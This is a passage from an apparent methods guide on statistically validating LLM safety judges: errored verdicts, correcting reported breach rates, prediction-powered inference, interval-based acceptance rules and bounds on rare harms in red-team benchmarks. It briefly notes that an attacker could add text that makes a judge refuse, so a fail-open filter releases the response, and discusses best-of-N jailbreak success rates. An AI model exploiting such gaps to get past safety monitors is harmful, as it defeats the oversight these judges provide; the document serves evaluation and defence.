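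The natural way to validate a judge is to run it as the tested model, with the human labels as the correct answers. The pattern-based scorers then count its unreadable verdicts as wrong, but when the same judge later grades another system, Inspect excludes them. If all 16 errors in the 200-case example were unreadable output, validation would show agreement of 85.5%, while the verdicts counted in later use would have agreement of 92.9%. Both figures are correct, but the first covers all 200 cases and the second covers only the 184 with readable verdicts.

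Repeated runs can also hide errors. If Inspect runs a case twice and gets one correct answer and one unscored result, the default average is 1.0, and the summary lists the case as scored. The unscored result appears only in the detailed log.

### Unreadable scans in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when a test gives no clear result. For example, calcium deposits can make parts of a CT scan of the heart's arteries unreadable. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) explains a 30-item checklist for studies of medical tests. Researchers who follow it state how they handled indeterminate results and missing data, show the flow of participants in a diagram, and publish the table of test results against true condition. The checklist does not prescribe one way of counting unclear results.

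Cohen and colleagues also warn that excluding patients whose condition or treatment interferes with a test can make the test look more accurate than it is. They give the example of exercise ECG studies that leave out patients on beta blockers, a heart medication. Excluding topics on which a safety judge tends to refuse to give a verdict could have the same effect.

*Use of 3×2 tables with an intention to diagnose approach* (Schuetz, Schlattmann and Dewey, 2012) examines how much the choice matters for CT scans of the heart's arteries. It uses 26 studies with 2,298 patients to compare the usual two-by-two table with a three-by-two table that keeps unreadable scans in the analysis. Counting the unreadable scans lowered pooled sensitivity (the medical term for recall) from 98.2% to 92.7%.

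The "intention to diagnose" approach counts an unclear result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes. It corresponds to the "count all as wrong" row above. The name comes from the idea that doctors ordered the scan to get a diagnosis, so a scan that gives none has failed. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a 2019 meta-analysis, calls this approach a worst-case scenario.

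That label matters because the worst case need not be the best estimate. *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* (2014) reanalysed the same 26 studies with a model that treats unreadable scans as missing data. Its estimates were close to those from excluding the unreadable scans, and the intention-to-diagnose estimates were lower. Treating the scans as missing assumes that they would have been as accurate as readable scans of patients with the same true condition. If that is right, counting them all as wrong understates how well doctors can read the scans. For safety judges, the assumption is doubtful when refusals depend on how extreme the content is, but a second judge or a person can test it on the errored cases.

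In a 2025 study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, 78 of 285 blood vessels could not be evaluated. Including them lowered accuracy from 87% to 66% and precision (positive predictive value) from 56% to 27%, while the share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95%. These figures are consistent with counting every unreadable vessel as diseased. That rule would be sensible if patients with unreadable scans had another test anyway, so the right way to count unreadable results can depend on what happens next.

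### When to exclude errors

Excluding errored cases shows how accurate the judge is when it gives a verdict. A researcher testing whether a new grading prompt improves judgements may reasonably leave out server failures. Exclusion also makes sense when every errored case goes to a person or another judge, as long as someone measures that second step too.

It does not measure how well the whole pipeline works. Suppose the judge filters responses before users see them. If the system releases a response whenever the judge fails, 18 of the 80 breaches in the example reach users, and recall is 77.5%. An attacker could exploit this rule by adding text that makes the judge refuse. If the system blocks the response instead, recall rises to 92.5%, but the false-positive rate rises from 5.8% to 9.2%. If people review the 16 errored cases and decide them all correctly, the pipeline gets the best value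 on every metric, but they have to read 8% of the responses. The system's actual rule for errors determines which row of the table applies.

Excluding errored cases can also distort comparisons between judges. Suppose a second judge returns a verdict on all 80 breaches and catches 66 of them. Its recall is 82.5%, against 91.2% for the first judge after exclusion, even though it caught four more breaches. Exclusion helps the first judge by leaving out the 12 breaches it skipped, which may have been the hardest. Comparing the judges only on cases that both scored removes this advantage but still leaves out the skipped cases, so a fair comparison also includes the number of breaches each judge caught out of all 80.

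### What to report

A validation study should make it possible to reconstruct all five rows of the table. For that, annotators need to label the errored cases, preferably without knowing that the judge failed on them. The study can then show the errors by cause and true label. With invented causes for the 16 errors, the 200-case example would look like this:

| | Breaches | Non-breaches |
|---|---|---|
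| Attempted | 80 | 120 |
| Judge refused or filter blocked the call | 9 | 1 |
| Unreadable output | 2 | 1 |
| Timeout or server failure | 1 | 2 |
| Scored | 68 | 116 |

The study should report each metric with its own denominator. For the scored cases, the denominators are 68 for recall, 116 for the false-positive rate, 69 for precision and 184 for agreement. The study should also give worst-case and best-case values next to the main value and state which rule for counting errored cases the main value follows. If so few cases errored that the two bounds nearly coincide, one sentence is enough.

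The report should also state how many retries the researchers allowed and which errors triggered them. UK AISI warns that retries can favour certain types of input, because cases that fail more often get more attempts. In Inspect, retrying a case can also produce a new response from the tested model, and a human label for the old response then no longer applies. If a backup judge supplies missing verdicts, as in *MUSE*, the results apply to the two judges combined.

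Retries can help show why cases fail. If each attempt on a breach independently had a 15% chance of failing, a second attempt on the 12 errored breaches would leave only about 2 without a verdict. If nearly all 12 fail again, something in those cases is probably causing the errors, and further retries are unlikely to help.

The bootstrap should resample from all 200 attempted cases, with "no verdict" as a third outcome. For each resample, the program applies the chosen rule and computes the metrics, so the number of errors varies as it would in a new validation set. To include the uncertainty about the errored cases, it computes both the worst-case and the best-case recall in every resample. The combined interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the worst-case values to the 97.5th percentile of the best-case values, about 68% to 98% in this example. The corresponding limits from the Wilson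 formula are 67% and 97%. A cluster bootstrap should keep errored cases grouped with their requests, because a request that triggers a filter once is likely to do so again.

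## What the judge's error rates imply for a reported breach rate

A reported breach rate includes the judge's false alarms and leaves out its misses. Researchers can use the judge's recall and false-positive rate to estimate how many responses are breaches.

### From flags back to breaches

Let π be the true breach rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. The judge flags a share r of the breaches and a share f of everything else, so on average

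reported rate = rπ + f(1 − π).

Solving for the true rate gives

π = (reported rate − f) / (r − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The numerator subtracts the flags the judge would raise if there were no breaches. Dividing by r − f rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, because the reported rate can only range from f (no breaches) to r (all breaches).

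Suppose the *HarmBench* classifier flags 200 of 1,000 responses from a new system, and has the recall of 97.4% and false-positive rate of 16.0% that Gao's test implies. The corrected breach rate is (0.200 − 0.160) / (0.974 − 0.160), or about 5%. About 50 responses are therefore breaches, and the classifier caught 48 of them. It also flagged 152 of the 950 harmless responses, so roughly three in four flags are false alarms.

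Whether a judge overstates or understates the breach rate depends on the true rate, π. False positives and missed breaches cancel when π = f / (f + 1 − r), where f is the judge's false positive rate and r is its recall. For the classifier, they cancel at 86%, so it overstates any true rate below that. For Qwen2.5-7B, which misses most breaches, they cancel at about 1%, so it understates any higher true rate.

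The formula gives a negative answer if the reported rate is below f. A reported rate just under 16% could easily be due to chance. But if the classifier flagged only 100 of 1,000 responses, chance would be an unlikely explanation, and the classifier's false-positive rate would probably be lower on the new responses than on the validation set.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The 95% interval for the classifier's false-positive rate runs from 12% to 20%. At 12%, the corrected breach rate in the example is about 9%, and at 20% it is zero. Recall has little effect here, since raising it from 95% to 99%, the ends of its own interval, only lowers the corrected rate from 5.1% to 4.9%.

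The reported rate is uncertain too, and the bootstrap can combine both sources of uncertainty. Each round resamples the validation set to compute r and f, and separately resamples the verdicts on the test set (the responses whose breach rate is being estimated) to compute the reported rate. Putting these three numbers into the formula gives one corrected rate per round, and the percentiles of the corrected rates give the interval.

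Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* resamples the two sets separately in this way. In the example, the interval runs from about −1% to 10%, which a paper would report as 0% to 10%. Negative estimates should count towards the percentiles, because dropping them would raise the lower end. A Wilson interval for the reported rate alone is 18% to 23%, entirely above the corrected interval.

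A formula gives nearly the same answer. Lee and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, take the variance of the corrected rate to be

[ R(1 − R)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² r(1 − r)/m₁ ] / (r − f)²,

where R is the reported rate, n the number of test responses, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of non-breaches and breaches in the validation set. Their interval also uses pseudo-counts. For the example, it gives 0% to 10% as well.

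The three terms in the numerator show where the uncertainty comes from. In the example, the false-positive rate contributes about 70% of the variance, the test set about 30% and recall almost none. Grading 100,000 test responses instead of 1,000 would narrow the interval by only about a sixth.

Lee and colleagues tested their interval in a simulation with 1,000 test cases and a validation set of 200 labelled cases. Their positive class was a correct answer, and the simulated judge accepted 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. Over 10,000 repeats at each of 21 true rates, the interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. An interval around the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few of the 21 rates. The judge had the same error rates on both sets, so these results apply only when the validation set represents the test set well.

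They also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels. The interval is roughly shortest when

m₀ / m₁ = (1/R − 1) × √( f / (1 − r) ).

For the classifier at a reported rate of 20%, this means about ten non-breaches for every breach. Dividing the 596 labels that way would shrink the margin of error from about 5.5 points to 4.7, but it would leave only about 55 breaches, too few to measure recall precisely. A validation set designed to correct a low breach rate is therefore poorly suited to measuring what the judge misses.

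### Multiplying by precision

Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier and a reported rate of 20%, this gives 0.20 × 0.835, or about 17%, more than three times the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

The gap arises because the precision of 83.5% comes from a validation set in which 45% of completions are breaches. In the example with 1,000 responses, only 5% are breaches, so precision falls to 24% if the error rates stay the same. About three in four of the classifier's flags are then false alarms, compared with about one in six in the validation set.

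The correction also does not account for missed breaches. Multiplying the reported rate by precision gives the share of all responses that are both breaches and flagged, so recovering the true rate also requires dividing by recall. On Gao's own 596 completions, where the true rate is 45.3%, the correction gives 44.1% for the classifier but 7.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. Gao notes that a precision correction cannot make up for low recall.

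Multiplying the reported breach rate by the judge's precision is therefore valid when the precision applies to the test set's own flags and the judge misses almost nothing. The most direct way to meet the first condition is to label a random sample of those flags. *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes closer to this than Gao does, because its human labels cover flagged responses from the same attacks and models whose success rates it corrects. If the labelled flags are representative, the result is a minimum for the true rate, since nobody checked the responses that the judge passed. In one comparison, the correction moved the best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest.

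Best-of-N tries many variations of a request, and standard practice counts the request as a success if the judge flags any of the responses. Error rates measured on single responses therefore do not apply to whole requests. With a false-positive rate of just 0.01% per response, a judge would have a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 independent harmless responses. Nguyen and colleagues recommend stating whether a percentage counts individual answers or requests with at least one successful answer.

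Precision measured on single responses can understate how many attacks succeeded, because when the judge flags several responses to one request, only one of them has to be a real breach. Across the labelled responses in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, about 22% of flags were correct. Five independent flags with that precision would include at least one real breach 70% of the time. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first. But flags on the same request probably often share a cause, so five of them are weaker evidence than five independent flags would be.

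### Labelling part of the test set

Human labels are sometimes better used to estimate the breach rate directly than to correct the judge's flags. If researchers labelled 596 randomly chosen responses from the new system and found 30 breaches, the Wilson interval for the breach rate would be 3.5% to 7.1%. Correcting the judge's flags with the same number of labels gives a much wider interval, 0% to 10%.

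Lee and colleagues derive the conditions under which correcting a judge is more precise than using the labels alone. If recall and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate) are equal, both must exceed about 85%, even when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case. With the classifier's error rates and unlimited test responses, correction is more precise only if the true breach rate is between about 21% and 95%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

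Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, uses both human labels and the judge's flags. Suppose the judge flags 20% of 10,000 responses. Researchers label a random 600 of them and find 30 breaches (5.0%). The judge had flagged 126 of those 600 (21.0%), a slightly larger share than in the whole set, so the sample's breach rate is probably slightly too high. The original method subtracts the full 1-point difference from the 5.0%, which gives an estimate of 4.0%.

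A later version, PPI++, subtracts only part of the difference. As Fiedler writes it,

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in the test set − judge's rate in the sample).

The method chooses λ to minimise the variance. Here λ would be about a quarter, which gives an estimate of 4.8%. If the judge's verdicts were unrelated to the labels, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would depend on the human labels alone. Compared with using human labels alone, adding the classifier's verdicts would narrow the interval by only about a tenth at a true rate of 5%, and by about two fifths at 45%.

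Each of these methods assumes that some property is the same in the labelled set and the test set. The table shows their results for a reported rate of 20%, with Gao's 596 completions as the labelled set.

| Method | What must stay the same | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by precision | precision, with no misses | 17% |
| Add the breaches expected among passed responses | share of breaches among flagged and among passed responses | 19% |
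| Prediction-powered inference, original version | difference between the human and the judge's rate | 12% |
| Rogan–Gladen | recall and false-positive rate | 5% |

Prediction-powered inference should use labels from the test set or from similar responses, not from a set with a different share of breaches. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the judge's error rates fixed and changed only the share of positives in the labelled set. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased, but the other estimates became biased.

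But 5% is not necessarily the right estimate here. Mazeika and colleagues chose their completions by classifier verdict, so 19% would be the better estimate if the 1,000 new responses came from the same pool. In the study by Wan and colleagues, the classifier had a recall of 56% and a false-positive rate of 0.6%, which would give a Rogan–Gladen estimate of 35%.

Labelling 50 randomly chosen flags from the new responses would help to show which of Gao's figures apply to those responses. About 12 of the 50 flags should be real breaches if the recall and false-positive rate apply, and about 42 if the precision does.

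### When recall is barely above the false-positive rate

The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by r − f, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. When J is small, a small change in the reported rate produces a large change in the corrected rate. Qwen2.5-3B has a recall of 5.9% and a false-positive rate of 0.6%, so its J is about 0.05. With this judge, a reported rate of 3% is corrected to 45%, and a reported rate of 4% is corrected to 64%. Its precision of 88.9% does not reveal this sensitivity.

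Comparing two models is even riskier if researchers correct both results with labels from only one model. Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read two smaller models' reasoning, but not their final answers, and decided whether it led to the correct choice. Fiedler used a third of the questions as the labelled set and the rest as the test set. In biology, Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% of the test questions correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8%, a difference of 4.8 points. The table shows what Fiedler estimated from Mistral Large's verdicts.

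| Method | Source of labels | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | Qwen only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate | both models, twice as many labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | both models, same number as shared | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |
| PPI++ | both models, twice as many labels | +14.2 | +9.0 to +19.5 |

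The shared correction put the wrong model ahead by 33 points, with an interval far from zero. When both models share the same r and f, f cancels from the difference between the two corrected rates, leaving the reported difference divided by J. Mistral Large's J on Qwen's answers was 0.38, and −12.7 divided by 0.38 is about −33. Dividing by a positive number cannot change which model leads, so a shared correction makes the gap look larger but can never fix a reversed ranking.

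The uncorrected ranking was wrong because the judge was much worse at assessing Gemma's answers, where J was 0.09. Separate corrections removed most of the error, but dividing by such a small J made the interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the order right but overstated the lead. Both of its intervals in the table exclude the true value.

Fiedler recommends estimating J for each model and reporting an interval for the difference. In biology, this interval was −0.46 to −0.13, which is clear evidence against sharing labels. But an interval that includes zero does not make sharing safe. In mathematics, the interval was −0.25 to 0.02, yet the shared correction estimated Gemma's lead at −8.9 points (interval −15.6 to −3.0) when its true lead was 0.3. PPI++ with separate labels estimated the lead at −0.9 (interval −8.4 to 5.9).

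If a judge's false-positive rate differs between models, that alone can distort a comparison of safe models. On the labelled responses for the FAR.AI leaderboard, Timm and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.3% overall. The difference could be chance, because there were only 8 false positives. If it is real, correcting Gemini's result with the overall rate would leave its breach rate about 3 percentage points too high when breaches are rare, which could decide the ranking between two models with breach rates of a few percent.

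### Limiting the judge's possible error rates

With few human labels, the estimates of recall and the false-positive rate are noisy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood to try to reduce this noise. The method estimates the true breach rate, recall and the false-positive rate together by finding the values that make all the observed counts most probable. These counts are the four cells of the two-by-two table for the human-labelled responses, and the numbers of flagged and passed responses among those that only the judge graded.

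The constraint keeps recall and the false-positive rate each within a 75% Bayesian interval calculated from the labelled responses, so the search can't settle on error rates that the labels make implausible. Prediction-powered inference has no such limits because it uses the verdicts only as a signal correlated with the labels and never estimates the judge's error rates. In large samples, unconstrained maximum likelihood is as precise as PPI++, so any advantage the constrained method has over PPI++ must come from the limits.

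The limits also bias the estimate when they exclude the true error rates, which should happen about a quarter of the time for each 75% interval. Shen and colleagues accept some bias to get estimates that vary less from sample to sample. On SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, they estimated how often Alpaca-7B produced unsafe responses, using Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. The mean squared error, which combines bias and random variation, was around 9% lower than for PPI++ and similar methods, a modest gain that roughly matches the effect of 10% more human labels.

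A second version groups the responses by the judge's confidence and estimates error rates separately for each group. With few labels, its mean squared error on SafeRLHF was more than 30% lower than the competing methods'. On a set of toxic online comments, where the task was to estimate a classifier's error rate, the reduction was up to 23%. Both versions need human labels for responses from the system under test, so neither solves the problem of reusing labels from another model.

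The mathematical analysis covers only the simpler case in which the judge's error rates are fixed in advance. If the fixed values are wrong, collecting more data doesn't remove the bias, so unconstrained methods eventually do better. At a true breach rate of 5%, an error in the assumed false-positive rate shifts the estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in the assumed recall.

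## Why decisions should rest on interval bounds

Researchers usually validate a safety judge to decide whether to use it, and it is safer to base that decision on the unfavourable end of each confidence interval than on the point estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* notes that evaluations with a language model as judge typically report a point estimate without an interval. Under the safer rule, researchers accept the judge only if the lower bound of its recall is at least the required minimum and the upper bound of its false-positive rate is no higher than the permitted maximum. If the application also needs a minimum precision, the lower bound of precision has to reach that too.

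Suppose the required recall is 90%, a judge's true recall is 88%, and the validation set has 50 breaches. The judge's estimated recall reaches 90% if it catches at least 45 of them, which happens 44% of the time. Under the Wilson rule, catching 49 is not enough, because the lower bound would be only 89.5%. The judge would have to catch all 50, and the chance of that is 0.88⁵⁰, or 0.2%.

The stricter rule also rejects good judges. A judge with a true recall of 97% catches all 50 breaches only 22% of the time. The table shows the chance of acceptance at several values of true recall, and includes results for the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound.

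| True recall | Estimate at least 90% (45 of 50) | Two-sided Wilson bound (50 of 50) | One-sided Clopper–Pearson bound (49 of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 44% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| 90% | 62% | 0.5% | 3.4% |
| 95% | 96% | 8% | 28% |
| 97% | 99.6% | 22% | 56% |
| 99% | nearly 100% | 61% | 91% |

A two-sided 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Only the lower end matters when deciding whether a judge's recall is high enough, so the decision can use a one-sided 95% bound, which allows the full 5% chance of error at that end. In this example, using the one-sided bound more than doubles the good judge's chance of passing, and a judge with a true recall of exactly 90% still passes less than 5% of the time.

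The one-sided Wilson bound is too lenient here. It would accept a judge that detects 25 of 25 breaches, a result that a judge with 90% recall achieves 7% of the time. Clopper–Pearson is therefore the better choice for a one-sided rule. Researchers should choose the bound before they see the results, since a score of 49 out of 50 passes under one rule in the table and fails under another.

### How many breaches the rule needs

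A judge with a recall of exactly 90% catches n breaches in a row with probability 0.9ⁿ. A perfect score shows with 95% confidence that recall is above 90% only if this probability is at most 5%, which takes at least 29 breaches (ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4). Showing that recall is above 95% takes 59 breaches, and above 99% takes 299. With a two-sided interval, the numbers rise to 36, 72 and 368.

Each permitted miss increases the number of breaches needed. The table shows the smallest number that keeps the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound above the minimum.

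| Misses | Minimum recall 90% | Minimum recall 95% | Minimum recall 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 5 | 103 | 208 | 1,049 |
| 10 | 167 | 336 | 1,693 |

These are the smallest sets that can pass, and a good judge may still fail on them by bad luck. If the minimum is 90%, a judge with a true recall of 97% has an 81% chance of passing with 76 breaches and a 91% chance with 103. A judge with a true recall of 95% needs about 180 breaches for an 80% chance.

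The same numbers apply to false alarms. A judge that raises none on 59 harmless cases has shown a false-positive rate below 5%. Precision needs more care because it depends on how common breaches are. If 1% of responses are breaches and recall is 90%, the false-positive rate must be below about 0.9% for at least half of the judge's flags to be correct. Showing that takes 329 harmless cases without a false alarm.

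### What a bootstrap bound would accept

A rule based on percentile bootstrap bounds would accept a judge that caught 5 of 5 breaches, because the interval is then 100–100%. A judge with a true recall of 88% would also catch all 5 more than half the time. The Wilson lower bound for 5 of 5 is 57%.

Raising the minimum number of breaches does not fully solve the problem. With 50 breaches, a judge that detects 48 passes under the bootstrap bound, because the lower end of the interval is exactly 90%. A judge whose true recall is 90% detects at least 48 of 50 breaches 11% of the time. The remedy is Clopper–Pearson or Wilson bounds, or pseudo-counts where F1 or kappa requires a bootstrap.

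### Accept, reject or collect more labels

Researchers should reject a judge only if its whole interval is below the minimum. If the interval includes the minimum, the judge may still be good enough, and the researchers need more labels to decide. With 50 breaches and two-sided Wilson intervals, they would accept a judge that detects all 50, reject one that detects 40 or fewer, and remain undecided about one that detects 41 to 49. The judge with a true recall of 88% ends up undecided 93% of the time, so 50 breaches are rarely enough to decide on a judge near the minimum.

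*Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a similar three-way rule to check whether a language model's stated confidence carries information about its mistakes. A model fails one check if it stays confident on at least 95% of its errors and the Wilson lower bound is above 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed confident on 23 of 24 errors, but the lower bound was 80%, so the verdict was "Indeterminate". In a simulation of a model that stays confident 97% of the time whether it is right or wrong, the model failed the check in 30% of runs with 40 errors and 91% of runs with 150.

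Testing again after every batch of new labels gives a bad judge extra chances to pass. Suppose researchers check a judge after 29, 46 and 61 breaches and accept it as soon as it meets the standard in the table. A judge with a recall of exactly 90% then passes 9% of the time instead of at most 5%. If the researchers plan the three checks in advance and use a 98.3% bound at each, that judge's overall chance of passing stays below 5%.

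### Several requirements and several judges

Requiring a judge to pass on recall, precision and the false-positive rate does not require wider intervals. A judge whose recall is too low can be accepted only if its recall bound is wrong, which happens at most 5% of the time regardless of the other metrics. The wider intervals recommended earlier for pairs of metrics are for claiming that both intervals contain their true values.

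Each added requirement lowers the chance that a good judge passes them all. If a judge has an 80% chance of passing on recall and, independently, an 80% chance of passing on the false-positive rate, it has a 64% chance of passing both. Requiring a minimum recall in each of five domains, with an independent 80% chance of passing in each, would reduce the chance of passing all five to 33%. Each domain therefore needs enough breaches of its own to make a good judge very likely to pass there.

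Choosing the best of several judges makes a false pass more likely, because any one of them can pass by luck. If five grading prompts each have a true recall of 88% and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one reaches an estimated 90% on 50 breaches is 94%. Interval bounds reduce this problem but don't remove it. With ten independent prompts whose true recall is exactly 90%, the chance that at least one passes the one-sided Clopper–Pearson rule is 29%. Prompts tested on the same cases usually share errors, so the real chance is probably lower.

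The cleanest solution is to choose the judge on one set and test only that judge on another. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) recommends this, or a Bonferroni correction if researchers have to reuse the data. The correction divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. With ten prompts, each would need a 99.5% bound, and the smallest set that can show a recall above 90% would grow from 29 breaches to 51. Cutoffs on a scoring scale count as candidates too if researchers tried several and kept the best.

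### A precedent in HIV testing

US regulators already use this kind of rule for medical tests. The eCFR regulation *Human immunodeficiency virus (HIV) nucleic acid (NAT) diagnostic and/or supplemental test* requires clinical studies to show a lower bound of the 95% confidence interval of at least 99% for both sensitivity (recall) and specificity. For tests used only at the point of care, outside a central laboratory, the minimum is 98%.

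Manufacturers and others objected to the requirement before it became final. According to the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) *Microbiology Devices; Reclassification of Human Immunodeficiency Virus Serological Diagnostic and Supplemental Tests* (2022), some argued that the large studies it required would discourage new tests. One commenter proposed a point estimate of 99% with a lower bound of only 95%. FDA refused because tests approved under that standard could give many more wrong results. For example, a test with a true sensitivity of 98% misses twice as many infected samples as a 99% test, but in a study of 200 infected samples it would meet the proposed standard 24% of the time.

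The same objection applies to safety judges, since a small research group may be unable to find 100 breaches. But a small study cannot reliably distinguish a good judge from a slightly inadequate one, and accepting the point estimate hides this. FDA answered the original objection by saying that the rule sets no minimum number of samples and that the number needed depends on how well the test performs. A group with few labels can also choose a lower minimum performance and justify it, as the regulation does for point-of-care tests.

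Some rules set minimums for both the point estimate and the lower confidence bound. The US criteria for certain influenza tests, reproduced by LegalFix, require a point estimate of at least 80% and set a separate minimum for the lower bound. Such a rule could prevent a safety judge from qualifying when its estimate is only just above the minimum for the bound, even if a very large study has made the interval narrow. The requirement on the estimate adds nothing if the minimum for the bound is already as high as the application needs.

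### Weighing the costs of mistakes

A fixed 95% level applies the same standard to every decision, even though the harm from an error differs greatly between a judge that screens for weapons instructions and one that screens for rude language. The alternative is to choose the decision with the lowest expected loss. This requires a prior probability that the judge is bad and an estimate of how much worse it is to accept a bad judge than to reject a good one.

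Suppose a judge's true recall is either 88% (bad) or 97% (good), and both are equally likely before the test. The number of breaches it catches out of 50 changes those odds. Accepting the judge has the lower expected cost when the cost ratio is below the value in the last column.

| Breaches caught | Odds of bad to good | Accept if the cost of accepting a bad judge, divided by the cost of rejecting a good one, is below |
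|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 to 130 | 130 |
| 49 | 1 to 30 | 30 |
| 48 | 1 to 6.7 | 6.7 |
| 47 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 45 | 13 to 1 | 0.08 |

If accepting a bad judge is 10 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the best rule is to accept a judge with 49 or 50 hits, which matches the one-sided Clopper–Pearson rule. If it is 100 times as harmful, the best rule is to accept only a judge with all 50. Accepting a judge with 45 hits, as the point-estimate rule does, makes sense only if rejecting a good judge is about 13 times as harmful as accepting a bad one. That could be true if the only alternative were to have no judge.

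In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies the same reasoning to decisions about releasing a model. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, the evidence has to make the safe hypothesis at least 100 times as likely as the unsafe one. If the unsafe hypothesis is a harm rate of 1% and the safe one is 0.5%, this takes 915 independent prompts with no harmful responses.

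Expected cost is the better rule in principle, because it makes the value judgement explicit and can include the cost of more labels. But it is easier to manipulate. A developer who wants to use a judge can choose a favourable prior or a low cost ratio, and outsiders may be unable to show that either is wrong. A bound needs no prior, so it is better suited to published standards and to claims that others must check. The costs can still help to set the confidence level and the minimum, as long as both are set before the test.

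### What a bound leaves out

A bound covers only sampling error. The *HarmBench* classifier would easily meet a 90% minimum for recall on Gao's completions but would fail it on the responses labelled by Wan and colleagues. Acceptance should therefore apply only to a stated kind of response and end when the judge's model or prompt changes. Wrong labels can also lead to a wrong decision, as can errored cases unless the bound counts them as mistakes.

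Point estimates have the same problems and also ignore sampling error, so interval bounds are still the better basis for decisions. If a judge cannot pass on data resembling its own validation set, its results give us no reason to trust it on harder data.

A related method lets a judge withhold verdicts when it is unsure. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) sets an uncertainty threshold so that the error rate among the remaining verdicts stays below a limit with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. The judge first searches the web and abstains if it is still unsure. For breach detection, a single limit on all errors would be risky, because a judge that never flags anything can meet it when breaches are rare. Recall needs its own bound, with abstentions on true breaches included in the denominator.

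### Testing a system with an imperfect judge

The same logic applies to the system the judge is grading. Feng and colleagues test whether a system's true failure rate is below a limit L, using a small set with human labels and a large set with only the judge's verdicts. They assume the rate is at or above L and certify the system only if the data contradict this. They allow at most a 5% chance of certifying a system whose true rate is at or above L.

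The test converts the limit into a reported rate. A system exactly at the limit would be flagged at a rate of T = f + (r − f)L, where r is the judge's recall and f its false-positive rate. The system passes if its reported rate is below

T − 1.645 √( T(1 − T)/n + L² r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − L)² f(1 − f)/m₀ ),

where n is the number of responses graded only by the judge, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of breaches and non-breaches with human labels. The second and third terms under the root lower the cutoff to allow for uncertainty about the judge.

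T is 24.1% and the cutoff is 20.4% for a limit of 10% and 1,000 responses, using the *HarmBench* classifier's error rates from Gao's test. A system with 200 flagged responses would just pass, but it would fail if its reported rate of 20% were compared directly with the 10% limit.

The test assumes that both sets are independent samples from the same source and that the human labels are correct. According to the abstract, the test controls false certification in finite samples, but the theorem adds an error term to the 5% that shrinks only as the sets grow, so the real risk could exceed 5% when there are few labelled breaches. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may be imprecise for tiny labelled sets or rare failures, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future improvement.

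The experiments used simulated data, two small models that classify toxic or hateful comments, and Alpaca-7B's responses in SafeRLHF. The false certification rate stayed at about 5%. With a good judge, the test certified safe systems more often than human labels alone did, but prediction-powered inference usually did better still. A hypothetical version of the test, given the judge's exact error rates, beat every practical method. The main argument for the test is that its estimates of r and f show why a system failed to pass and whether a better judge would help.

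As with corrected breach rates, human labels alone sometimes do better than a test that uses a judge. If a system's true breach rate is 5% and the limit is 10%, the test with the *HarmBench* classifier certifies the system only about 56% of the time. Hand-labelling 596 of the system's own responses, which takes as many labels as Gao's test uses, would certify it more than 99% of the time.

### Harms too rare for a benchmark to rule out

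When a benchmark finds no harmful responses, the calculation is the same as for a judge with no misses. Kaur asks how likely a model with a given harm rate is to produce no harmful responses by luck. Keeping this chance below 5% takes 299 prompts for a harm rate of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. AdvBench's 520 requests are enough for a harm rate of 1%, but a model with a rate of 0.1% would pass all 520 59% of the time.

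A clean result still gives an upper bound on the breach rate, which for 520 prompts is 0.57%, or roughly one in 174. For very rare harms, that bound can be far above the rate that matters. Kaur compares two possible harm rates, one half the other, and calculates that if the higher rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 clean prompts cannot double the odds in favour of the lower one. Kaur does not claim that any particular kind of catastrophic harm is this rare, because those rates are mostly unknown.

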